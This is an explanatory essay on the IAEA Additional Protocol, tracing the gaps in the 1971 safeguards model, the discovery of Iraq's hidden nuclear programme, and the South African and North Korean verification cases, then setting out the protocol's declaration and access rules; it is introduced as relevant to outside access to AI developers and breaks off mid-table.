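# The Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements: its origin in Iraq, its record, and what it implies for outside access to AI developers

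## Nuclear inspections before 1991: what states owed and what inspectors could see

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state may sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear activity. It supplements an older inspection agreement that most countries without nuclear weapons already have. A state with a protocol in force tells the IAEA about its uranium mines, equipment factories and research plans as well as its nuclear material, and admits inspectors at short notice to places that the older agreement left closed. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, takes the agency's main decisions. It approved the model text in May 1997, six years after inspectors in Iraq found a weapons programme that ordinary inspections had missed. Because states choose whether to sign, the protocol's history is a long test of inspection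 by consent, and it bears on how much outsiders can learn about AI developers that let them in by choice.

### Why inspectors watch the material

A nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium or some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and obtaining either is most of the work. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, traces the whole design of the inspection system to the drafters' view that material was the main hurdle. The diplomats who drafted it around 1970 therefore set out to track material.

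Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two kinds of atom are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, for instance by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20%, and bomb designers generally want about 90%.

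Plutonium occurs in nature only in trace amounts. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste products, until a reprocessing plant separates it.

Both routes pass through plants with ordinary civil uses. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators keep enriching the uranium. The machines alone are therefore little evidence of a weapons program, so inspectors count the material that goes through them.

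Inspectors use the "significant quantity" as their yardstick. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from critical mass. The glossary also defines a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

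| Material | One significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The right-hand column largely determines how often inspectors need to visit. Inspectors who visited a store of plutonium metal once a year would discover a theft long after the thief had made the metal into weapon components.

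### The treaty and the agreement it requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in March 1970 and divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, though France and China did not join until 1992. They promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA "safeguards", the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether nuclear material stays out of weapons. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and to a share in the related trade and know-how. Every party also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

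The five weapon states owe no inspections under this bargain. Other countries worried that this would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Partly to reassure them, each of the five made a "voluntary offer" agreement, under which it lists some civil plants and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. These agreements are fairly weak, since they allow material to leave safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA found that material in the selected plants had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow, as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

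Before the NPT, the IAEA inspected only particular reactors and shipments, usually because a supplier had made inspection a condition of sale. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1968 rules for these inspections. A country could have both inspected and uninspected reactors. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements that cover only particular items.

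The NPT called for wider safeguards. A committee open to all IAEA members met from June 1970 to March 1971 to write a model agreement, which the Board approved in April 1971. The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement because the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of this material.

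### How an inspection worked

The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them by measurement. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA a list of all the nuclear material the agreement covers. The state and the IAEA then divide each plant into "material balance areas", zones where the material entering and leaving can be measured. They also agree on "strategic points", where inspectors may take measurements, attach seals or run cameras. The state then reports changes in stock every month, and the operator periodically counts all the nuclear material in each area.

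Then comes a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening count + additions − removals) − closing count

Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. The books should show 180 kg. If the operator finds 178.5 kg, the 1.5 kg difference might be plutonium stuck in the pipework, measurement error, or plutonium that someone has taken. The ambiguity is worse at larger plants. A factory that handles 1,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Seals and cameras help to reduce this ambiguity.

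Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own records, take independent measurements and samples, and check that the instruments are accurate. The stated aim is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Paragraph 30 of the model defines the technical result as the amount of material unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, with its margin of error. No one was required to assess the country as a whole.

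The drafters also protected states from too much inspection. The IAEA was to keep its requests for information and its routine visits to the minimum it needed to do its job. Inspectors gave 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, but they could make some routine visits unannounced. A reactor could receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. The state could reject individual inspectors and send escorts with the rest.

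### Correct declarations and complete ones

Inspectors can check a state's declaration for correctness, meaning that everything listed is present in the stated amounts, and for completeness, meaning that everything that should be listed is. Accountancy is much less useful for checking completeness, because inspectors can't check the accounts of a plant they don't know about.

On paper the 1971 model covers both, because the basic undertaking extends to all material, declared or not. The detailed procedures in its second half mostly serve correctness. An IAEA paper for its 1989 General Conference described the system as covering the full fuel cycle and, in the same sentence, as resting on checks at "certain strategic points". The gaps between those points were considerable:

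- On routine inspections, inspectors could enter only the strategic points of declared facilities and look at the records. They had no routine right to open the door of the next building on the same site, a gap that Iraq used.
- The main procedures began only when uranium was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. States had to report imports and exports of rawer material, unless it was for non-nuclear purposes, but a state that mined and milled its own uranium did not have to report the mine, the mill or the output.
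- A state could have small stocks exempted on request. "Small" went up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, exactly the amount that the IAEA's glossary now counts as one significant quantity.
- Nobody had to report trade in equipment. The NPT already barred exporters from supplying specialised nuclear equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the material it handled would be under safeguards. Exporters presumed that a buyer with a comprehensive agreement would use the equipment in an inspected plant, and so saw no reason to tell the IAEA.
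- Work without nuclear material stayed out of sight. Engineers can spend years making and spin-testing centrifuge rotors before any uranium goes in, and in practice states did not report such work until very close to that moment.
- States could describe a new plant very late. The 1971 text asks for design information "as early as possible" before material arrives and leaves the deadline to a more detailed document, the subsidiary arrangements. The standard wording there was 180 days before the first material came in. A government could therefore build an entire enrichment plant in secret and still be in compliance on the day it finished.

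Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the text of the 1971 model agreement and how it was applied. They wrote for a government that had pushed hard for the protocol, but the model's wording supports their criticism of the text. In practice, the IAEA rarely used its continuing right to recheck a plant's design after the plant opened, and it did not search published information systematically. They suggest that people perhaps assumed member states' intelligence services would detect any cheating and tell the IAEA where to look. No state gave the IAEA such evidence about Iraq before the 1991 war.

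Some of the omissions made sense in 1970. Tracking every tonne of ore would have cost a great deal, and enrichment was then so expensive and difficult that few countries could attempt it. The case for leaving out the early stages weakened as enrichment became cheaper.

The system seems to have served its narrower purpose well. Rosenthal and colleagues state that no significant diversion of material had occurred under an NPT agreement, and they attribute this to strong accounting. Undetected diversions would be missing from that record, but it fits what happened later, when the serious trouble came mainly from material and plants that states had never declared.

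### Special inspections

The 1971 model did allow inspectors to go beyond the strategic points in some cases. Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may make a "special inspection" if it considers that the information it has, including the state's own explanations, "is not adequate" for it to do its job. The IAEA and the state must then consult at once, and the IAEA may obtain access to further places "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. The Board can also decide, without waiting for that process to finish, that access is "essential and urgent", and the state must then comply without delay. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

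The IAEA therefore had the power to inspect undeclared sites through special inspections. Yet Rosenthal and colleagues found that this power "came to be thought of as confrontational", something a Director General would use only with a compelling case to put before the Board. The structure of the text probably encouraged this. Any access beyond the agreed points counted as special, whether inspectors wanted to see a suspected bomb factory or a storeroom across the corridor, and the model agreement had no milder procedure for minor requests. To request such access, the IAEA had to take the position that the state's account was inadequate. Other governments would read that as an accusation, and a Director General who made it and then found nothing would have a harder time making it again.

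In the two decades after 1971 the IAEA carried out one special inspection, at the request of Romania's new government, which wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done. In February 1992, soon after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's Board reaffirmed the power to carry out special inspections but added that it expected them "only on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues cannot tell whether the Board meant that violations would be rare or that the IAEA should hold back even when it suspected one. A year later the IAEA made its first request for a special inspection against a government's will, to North Korea, which refused.

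### Three meanings of "voluntary"

When inspectors wanted more access than they routinely had under the 1971 model, and a special inspection was too drastic, they needed the state's consent. People use "voluntary" for several kinds of consent that differ in important ways.

A government can invite inspectors to a place that no agreement requires it to open, as South Africa did in the early 1990s. Inspectors may learn a lot from such a visit, but the invitation does not oblige the government to allow another. If it refuses the next request, the Board has no violation to act on.

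Provisional application goes further. A state that has signed an Additional Protocol but not ratified it announces that it will follow the protocol in the meantime. Inspectors then work under the protocol's rules and do not need a new invitation each time. The state can still stop applying the protocol before it ratifies.

Joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary, but once a state's protocol enters into force, the state is legally obliged to give access. A 2002 IAEA booklet describes the process. The state asks for a protocol, the Board approves the text, and the state and the IAEA sign it. The protocol enters into force either on signature or when the state confirms in writing that it has met its domestic legal requirements. If the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, its protocol must contain every measure in the model protocol.

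A state's signature on a protocol is a poor guide to what inspectors can do there. By September 2002, 64 states had signed protocols, but only 27 had one in force or were applying it provisionally. Making agreements mandatory also had mixed results. The NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement within 18 months, but that month, 32 years after the treaty took effect, 49 of the 182 states with that duty still had no such agreement in force.

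## Iraq's hidden programme, and the tests in South Africa and North Korea

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, concluded in 1972. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These places took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by one of the chief inspectors of 1991. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, which no inspector had visited, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, prepared uranium for enrichment and tested enrichment machines.

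The IAEA learned this because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait to a US-led coalition. In April 1991, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and every related plant. The IAEA was to inspect at once, and then to destroy, remove or render harmless what it found. Inspectors could go to the sites that Iraq declared and to any others that a new UN Special Commission picked. These powers came from the Security Council, not from Iraq's safeguards agreement. That September, Canada's governor warned the IAEA's Board that Iraq's defeat had made these powers possible and that inspectors might not have them in a later case, according to the debate record in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

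### The search of 1991

According to the IAEA Director General's chronology, Iraq stated on 18 April that it had nothing to declare. The IAEA asked for clarification, and nine days later Iraq listed some nuclear material and facilities.

The first team, of 35 people, reached Tuwaitha in mid-May and found that bombs had hit every important building. It quickly located most of the uranium that inspectors had been checking before the war. Iraqi staff showed the team the pits in farmland where they had buried the used reactor fuel after moving it at the height of the bombing. But elsewhere on the site, someone had stripped the suspect buildings and burned records. In one area, someone had also wrecked buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere over them.

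The team also visited Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq claimed to make transformers. The inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for a transformer factory. They left without an explanation for either.

Just after the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha. Meanwhile, veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). An EMIS machine turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. The path of the lighter uranium-235 curves about 0.6% more tightly than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors.

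The United States had abandoned the method decades earlier as uneconomic, and few people expected to see it again. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, writes that Iraq picked it in 1981 because published literature described it well, the main equipment was not on export-control lists, and it needed no high-speed moving parts. Iraq designed Tarmiya to make 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, but by August 1990 the plant was at least a year behind schedule.

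In late June the second inspection team went to find the magnets. It knew which military camp held them, but the Iraqis kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team tracked them to a second camp and arrived unannounced. While others argued with the Iraqis at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two more drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads exposed.

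On 7 July, with the Security Council considering tighter sanctions, Iraq declared a large enrichment programme. The declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that, by Thorne's account, Iraq had never reported. In September the sixth inspection team found the weapon designers' papers, including a progress report on an implosion bomb, in two Baghdad buildings. When the team refused to give the papers back, Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for days. In October Iraq admitted that it had built the Al Atheer site for weapons work.

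Iraq was still withholding a good deal in August 1995, when General Hussein Kamel, whose ministry had run the programme, defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, and inspectors learned of a crash programme to build a bomb. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders had ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. The scientists were several months behind when the bombing stopped them in January 1991.

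That plan complicates the claim that the old agreements protected declared material well, because Iraq had decided to divert such material and nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught the diversion in time. The crash programme also suggests how hard it is to check that a state has declared everything. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) counted 34 IAEA teams and 573 site inspections between May 1991 and July 1997. In the first four of those years, inspectors did not discover the plan, even though they had far stronger rights than any safeguards agreement gives.

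### What Iraq had a duty to report

On 18 July 1991 the Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, the first such finding in the history of the NPT. The breach involved much less than the whole programme, because much of what Iraq built was exempt from reporting.

| Place | What Iraq did there | How it escaped inspection | Breach of the safeguards agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Separated plutonium, converted uranium and tested enrichment in undeclared buildings | Routine access stopped at strategic points in the declared facilities | Yes, where Iraq used unreported material |
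| Al Qaim | Made more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate | The reporting rules left out domestic uranium too impure for fuel or enrichment | No |
| Al Jesira | Converted the concentrate into purer compounds | Iraq did not declare the plant, and inspectors had no routine access to undeclared sites | Yes: the plant was running |
| Tarmiya | Enriched uranium by EMIS | As at Al Jesira | Yes: the plant was running |
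| Ash Sharqat | Built a copy of Tarmiya | Iraq owed design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Not yet |
| Al Furat | Built a centrifuge production plant | The same 180-day rule, and no duty to report work without nuclear material | Not yet |
| Al Atheer | Built a centre for developing and making weapons | As at Al Furat | Not yet |

Nearly all the breaches concerned uranium pure enough for safeguards to apply. France's governor told the Board that Iraq had hidden about 100 tons of natural uranium as uranium dioxide, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. It had also hidden two and a half tons as uranium tetrachloride, the feed for EMIS machines, and about 500 grams of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 4%.

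The plutonium embarrassed the IAEA more, though the amount was tiny, because Iraq had made it in a reactor that inspectors visited. Staff placed uranium in the IRT-5000 reactor at Tuwaitha without telling the IAEA, then dissolved it in a laboratory on the site. The Board heard of three grams, but the IAEA's 1997 report, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), put the total at about five, from three separate runs. Five grams is 1/1,600 of a significant quantity. An inspector comparing the declared fuel with the books would probably have found no discrepancy.

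Iraq argued that the amount was insignificant and the work experimental. Germany's governor replied that the IAEA might have exempted so small a quantity if Iraq had reported it. He seems to have been right about the law, but exemptions could be abused. Rosenthal and colleagues found that Iraq had used uranium exempted under the small-quantities rule for secret research at Tuwaitha.

At Al Qaim, by contrast, workers extracted uranium as a by-product of phosphate fertiliser. The first reportable step took place at Al Jesira, a site the IAEA did not know about, so inspectors did not know how much uranium was going in and could not notice that it had disappeared. Accounts conflict on whether Iraq declared its imported uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues state that Iraq properly declared the concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, whereas Thorne includes purchases from both countries,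 and from Brazil, in the 400 tonnes that Iraq had not reported.

The 180-day rule was even more lenient. Iraq planned to finish the buildings at Ash Sharqat in late 1990 and install the enrichment machines in the mid-1990s. Without breaking its safeguards agreement, it could have left the buildings undeclared for several years and installed the machines in secret too, as long as it declared the plant 180 days before uranium arrived.

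Iraq also exploited the gap in trade reporting. It bought designs and equipment for Al Jesira, high-voltage power supplies for the EMIS machines, and whole centrifuge assemblies. German centrifuge experts gave help Albright considers key to Iraq's progress between 1988 and 1990. Any of these sales might have prompted someone to ask which inspected plant the goods were for.

The weapons work still broke the NPT, and Britain's governor called Iraq "indisputably in breach". Canada's governor argued that the 1971 model agreement was not to blame, since Iraq had set out to evade its commitments. That argument holds for Al Jesira and Tarmiya, which an honest government would have declared. It is weaker for Al Qaim and Ash Sharqat, which Iraq could leave undeclared without breaking safeguards rules.

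### What other governments suspected

At least one government had suspicions about Tarmiya before the war. In the year before the war, several governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme. They did not give the IAEA evidence it could use. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that purchase records would not have identified a suspect site, and without one the IAEA had no location to request access to.

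The lead on Tarmiya at least identified a specific site, but entry would have required a special inspection, and Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that such a lead would have justified one without much more powerful evidence. The lead was also partly wrong. Before the first team left Vienna in May 1991, officials told it to look for centrifuge enrichment at Tarmiya, but the plant used EMIS. If the Director General had demanded entry in 1990 on the same information, his inspectors would have been searching for centrifuges that were not there. They might still have noticed something odd, as the first team did, but Iraq could have called the accusation false.

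After the war the IAEA made substantial use of member states' intelligence for the first time. Governments pointed the first team to suspect buildings at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, the second to the hidden EMIS equipment, and the sixth to the weapon designers' papers. The intelligence was more reliable about where to look than about what was there. Much of the correction came from inspectors on the ground, whose photographs let the Manhattan Project veterans make sense of Tarmiya. Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Security Council and the Board that the IAEA would need such outside information to find undeclared work elsewhere.

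### How swipe samples work

The IAEA also took its first swipe samples in Iraq, using a technique that only member states' intelligence services had used before. Plants that process uranium or plutonium shed fine dust, and cleaning rarely removes all of it. An inspector wipes a bench, door frame or ventilation duct with a clean cotton cloth, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory.

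The simplest analysis measures the whole cloth at once and gives the average enrichment of the uranium on it. This average can hide a single particle of highly enriched uranium. If a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90%, the average is about 0.8% uranium-235, so close to the natural 0.7% that an analyst could easily miss the difference.

Particle analysis measures the grains one at a time. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across holds roughly ten billion uranium atoms, which is enough for a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates charged atoms by mass and counts them. Measured alone, the enriched grain shows up as 90% enriched. A government that wants to hide past enrichment therefore has to remove practically every grain from every surface an inspector might wipe.

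Analysts can also estimate when plutonium was last purified. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 at about 5% a year. Reprocessing removes the americium along with the waste, so analysts can estimate the date by measuring how much has built up since. Samples that give different dates point to more than one purification.

The method works only if the inspector can get into the building, or very near it, and a trace does not reveal how much material passed through or who brought it. According to a United Nations report on an inspection in autumn 1991, samples from four places at and around Tuwaitha regularly contained uranium enriched to 93%, with an isotopic make-up different from French uranium. Iraq's own enrichment plants were nowhere near producing such material, by Albright's account. Inspectors needed records, interviews and more samples to investigate where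 the uranium came from.

### South Africa

The IAEA had the Security Council's backing when it used its new techniques in Iraq. At about the same time, it had to check whether South Africa's and North Korea's declarations were complete, with only the authority of ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreements. Both countries had run important nuclear plants for years without inspection, so inspectors had to reconstruct the plants' past operations.

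South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement on 16 September. Four days later the IAEA's General Conference asked the Director General to verify that the country's list of nuclear material was complete. Inspections began that November. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how inspectors spent months comparing old operating records with the accounts and analysing the material. They needed the government's help to enter closed plants and read their archives.

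The reasoning resembles ordinary accounting over the whole life of a plant. If the operating records show how much enriched uranium a plant made, that amount should equal the present stock plus whatever went into waste, fuel or losses. A gap may mean poor record-keeping or a hidden store. This work can be described as "constructing a nuclear history", a topic listed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a recorded discussion published by the US government laboratory PNNL.

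South Africa's first declaration did not mention nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues note that it arguably did not have to, if the country no longer had any weapons or undeclared material when it joined the treaty. Inspectors nevertheless investigated two suspicious places: a nuclear test shaft at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned laboratory for chain-reaction experiments, just outside the security fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site. The IAEA pressed for an explanation of both, and of some discrepancies in the material accounts.

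On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, puts the number at six and calls the announcement surprising. Rosenthal and colleagues say that the IAEA's questions contributed to the decision to disclose. South Africa then asked the IAEA to verify the dismantling. It let inspectors go to any relevant place, take environmental samples, and interview former managers and workers. The IAEA added nuclear-weapons specialists to its team.

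*South Africa* (1993), dated six days after the announcement, records the government's position that it had already destroyed all the weapon components, including drawings and computer software. Despite the government's openness, inspectors therefore had to rely more heavily on people's memories and the records that survived. They eventually found no indication that the list of nuclear material was incomplete. This careful wording was probably the strongest available, because inspectors can search widely and find no contradictions but still cannot show that the list includes every kilogram a plant ever made.

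South Africa is the strongest evidence for access by invitation, because the government let inspectors go far beyond the usual strategic points and the IAEA reached a credible answer. But it was also an unusually easy case, since the government had given up its weapons before the inspectors arrived and wanted the world to believe that it had. Even so, it kept the weapons programme secret for the first 16 months of inspections, and inspectors had begun to find traces of the programme before the government admitted to it.

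### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). Its first declaration, in May, listed several plants at Yongbyon that the country had never officially disclosed, including a 5-megawatt reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large reprocessing plant. North Korea declared less than 100 grams of separated plutonium, all of which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990.

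Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and swiped the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which operators handle plutonium. Plutonium's mix of isotopes depends on how long its fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. Blix told the Security Council that North Korea's were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times.

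The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Examining more waste might have narrowed the range, and waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, or about 1,600 cubic metres for the 8 kg in one significant quantity.

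The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. One was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. Their hosts had described it as single-storey, and the officials saw some military equipment inside. Images taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the second place, images from that autumn showed people covering the site with earth, erasing the road to it and planting trees.

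Blix first tried to use an earlier invitation from North Korea's atomic energy minister, who had said IAEA officials could see any site, declared or not. At a meeting in Vienna late in 1992, Blix asked to visit the two places under that invitation, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. The minister's side did not refuse, but objected that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", and then stopped giving positive answers. Because the invitation carried no legal duty, North Korea had been able to let officials look around the upper floor while keeping them away from the evidence.

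On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), a military label could not exempt a site that the IAEA had reason to think relevant, although inspectors would discuss ways to protect real secrets. The IAEA also said it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be, because its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration.

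The second answer was important because the images came from the United States, which was still formally at war with North Korea. On their own, they would have been easy to dismiss as an American accusation. The samples gave the IAEA independent grounds for suspicion, and the images showed it where to look. When the Board saw the images in a closed meeting that February, its members were "stunned to silence", as Rosenthal and colleagues put it. A year earlier, governors had disagreed over whether the IAEA should use intelligence from member states at all. This time they decided without a vote that access was "essential and urgent".

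In North Korea, unlike in most of Iraq, the suspect activity had taken place in or beside declared plants, so IAEA inspectors on ordinary visits could collect the first samples that contradicted the country's declaration. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel at a separate secret site, inspectors would have had much less evidence under the old agreement.

North Korea refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. Fischer thought the Council's reluctance to enforce the agreement was perhaps more serious than the IAEA's own difficulties. North Korea's refusal had confirmed other governments' suspicions and given the Board a clear violation to report, but the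 IAEA still had no samples from the two sites.

The United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. The IAEA then wanted to watch North Korea unload its 5-megawatt reactor, because the position and condition of the fuel rods could have shown how much fuel had been removed earlier. But in May 1994 operators unloaded the rods so quickly and in such disorder that it became virtually impossible to reconstruct the core's history.

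The United States then proposed sanctions, North Korea warned that they would mean war, and in October 1994 the two governments reached a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion. Inspectors could enter the suspected waste stores only after a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. Fischer thought the deal worthwhile if it really ended the weapons programme. The United States had in effect secured a halt to further plutonium production and accepted not knowing how much North Korea already had. At the end of 1995 the IAEA still could not verify that North Korea's declaration of May 1992 was complete.

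## What the protocol obliges a state to declare and open

The model protocol, published as INFCIRC/540, has 18 articles and two annexes. The NPT Briefing Book reprints the articles in full. A state that joins keeps its safeguards agreement, including the accounting and inspections under it. If the two texts conflict, the protocol prevails.

### The expanded declaration

Article 2 lists what the state must describe, in what is usually called the expanded declaration. Article 3 sets the deadlines.

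| Subject | What the state provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on nuclear sites | A map of each site, and the use of every building on it | Within 180 days of entry into force, with updates by 15 May each year |
| Uranium mines and ore-processing plants | Location, status, capacity and total national output | As above |
| Uranium too impure for fuel or enrichment | Amount, composition and use, wherever a location holds more than ten tonnes | As above |
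| Material exempted from safeguards | Amounts, uses and locations | As above |
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Description and location of any work the government funds, authorises or controls, at home or abroad | As above |
| Manufacture of sensitive equipment (Annex I) | Scale of operations at each location | As above |
| Future plans | Approved general plans for the next ten years | As above |
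| Exports of specified equipment and materials (Annex II) | Type, quantity, date and intended place of use | Every quarter, within 60 days of its end |
| Imports of the same items | Confirmation of what the exporting state reported | Within 60 days of an IAEA request |
| Waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, after safeguards on it have ended | Changes of location, and any plan to process it further | By 15 May each year for moves; 180 days before processing |

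Iraq could leave much of this undeclared without breaking its safeguards agreement. Under a protocol, it would have had to declare the uranium plant at Al Qaim, the other buildings at Tuwaitha and the centrifuge factory at Al Furat. The plant at Ash Sharqat, a copy of the one at Tarmiya, would probably have belonged in the ten-year plan.

A government with a secret programme would presumably leave it out of the new declaration too. The declaration still helps because it gives the IAEA claims it can check and, if they are false, disprove. Before 1991, a state could have an undeclared building on a nuclear site without contradicting anything it had told the IAEA. Under the protocol, an analyst can compare the state's own map of the site with a satellite photograph and ask about any building missing from the map.

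Annex I covers manufacturing and construction, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle highly radioactive material. It also includes making electromagnetic isotope separators, the machines that came as a surprise at Tarmiya. Annex II covers trade, and its list comes from the guidelines that the main nuclear exporters already used to control their exports. An exporting state tells the IAEA where the buyer intends to use each item, and the IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery, which gives it two governments' accounts of the same shipment. The check doesn't work if the exporting country has no protocol, because importers don't have to report unless the IAEA asks.

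The figures for mines and impure uranium do not have to meet accounting standards, so inspectors cannot calculate a material balance as they do at a fuel plant. They look for inconsistencies instead. If a country's mines produce 50 tonnes of uranium a year and its only declared conversion plant receives 30, the country should be able to explain where the other 20 tonnes went.

A state has lighter obligations for private research. If the research is on enrichment, reprocessing or the most sensitive waste, the state must only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the IAEA. It need not report other private research that uses no nuclear material, such as reactor design. Rosenthal and colleagues trace these gaps to worries about what some constitutions would let governments demand of private citizens. But the governments that negotiated the model protocol refused to let a state cite its own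 legislation as a reason for withholding information, so a government that lacks the legal power to collect what it owes has to pass a law.

The state also draws the boundaries of its nuclear sites, and could in principle leave out places like the abandoned laboratory beside South Africa's Pelindaba site. Article 2 lets the IAEA name a place outside a site if it thinks the place "might be functionally related" to the work inside. The state must then make every reasonable effort to identify who works there and describe what they do.

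### Where inspectors may go, and on what grounds

The protocol's term for a visit is "complementary access". The drafters distinguished this from inspection because routine inspections to check declared material continue under the older agreement. The grounds for complementary access depend on the place.

| Place | Permitted ground | What inspectors may do there | If the state says it cannot provide access |
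|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site, and other declared locations with nuclear material or ore, such as mines | To assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. The IAEA needs no prior suspicion | Look around, measure radiation and take environmental samples. They may also apply seals on sites, and count material and check records at the other locations | The text offers no alternative to access |
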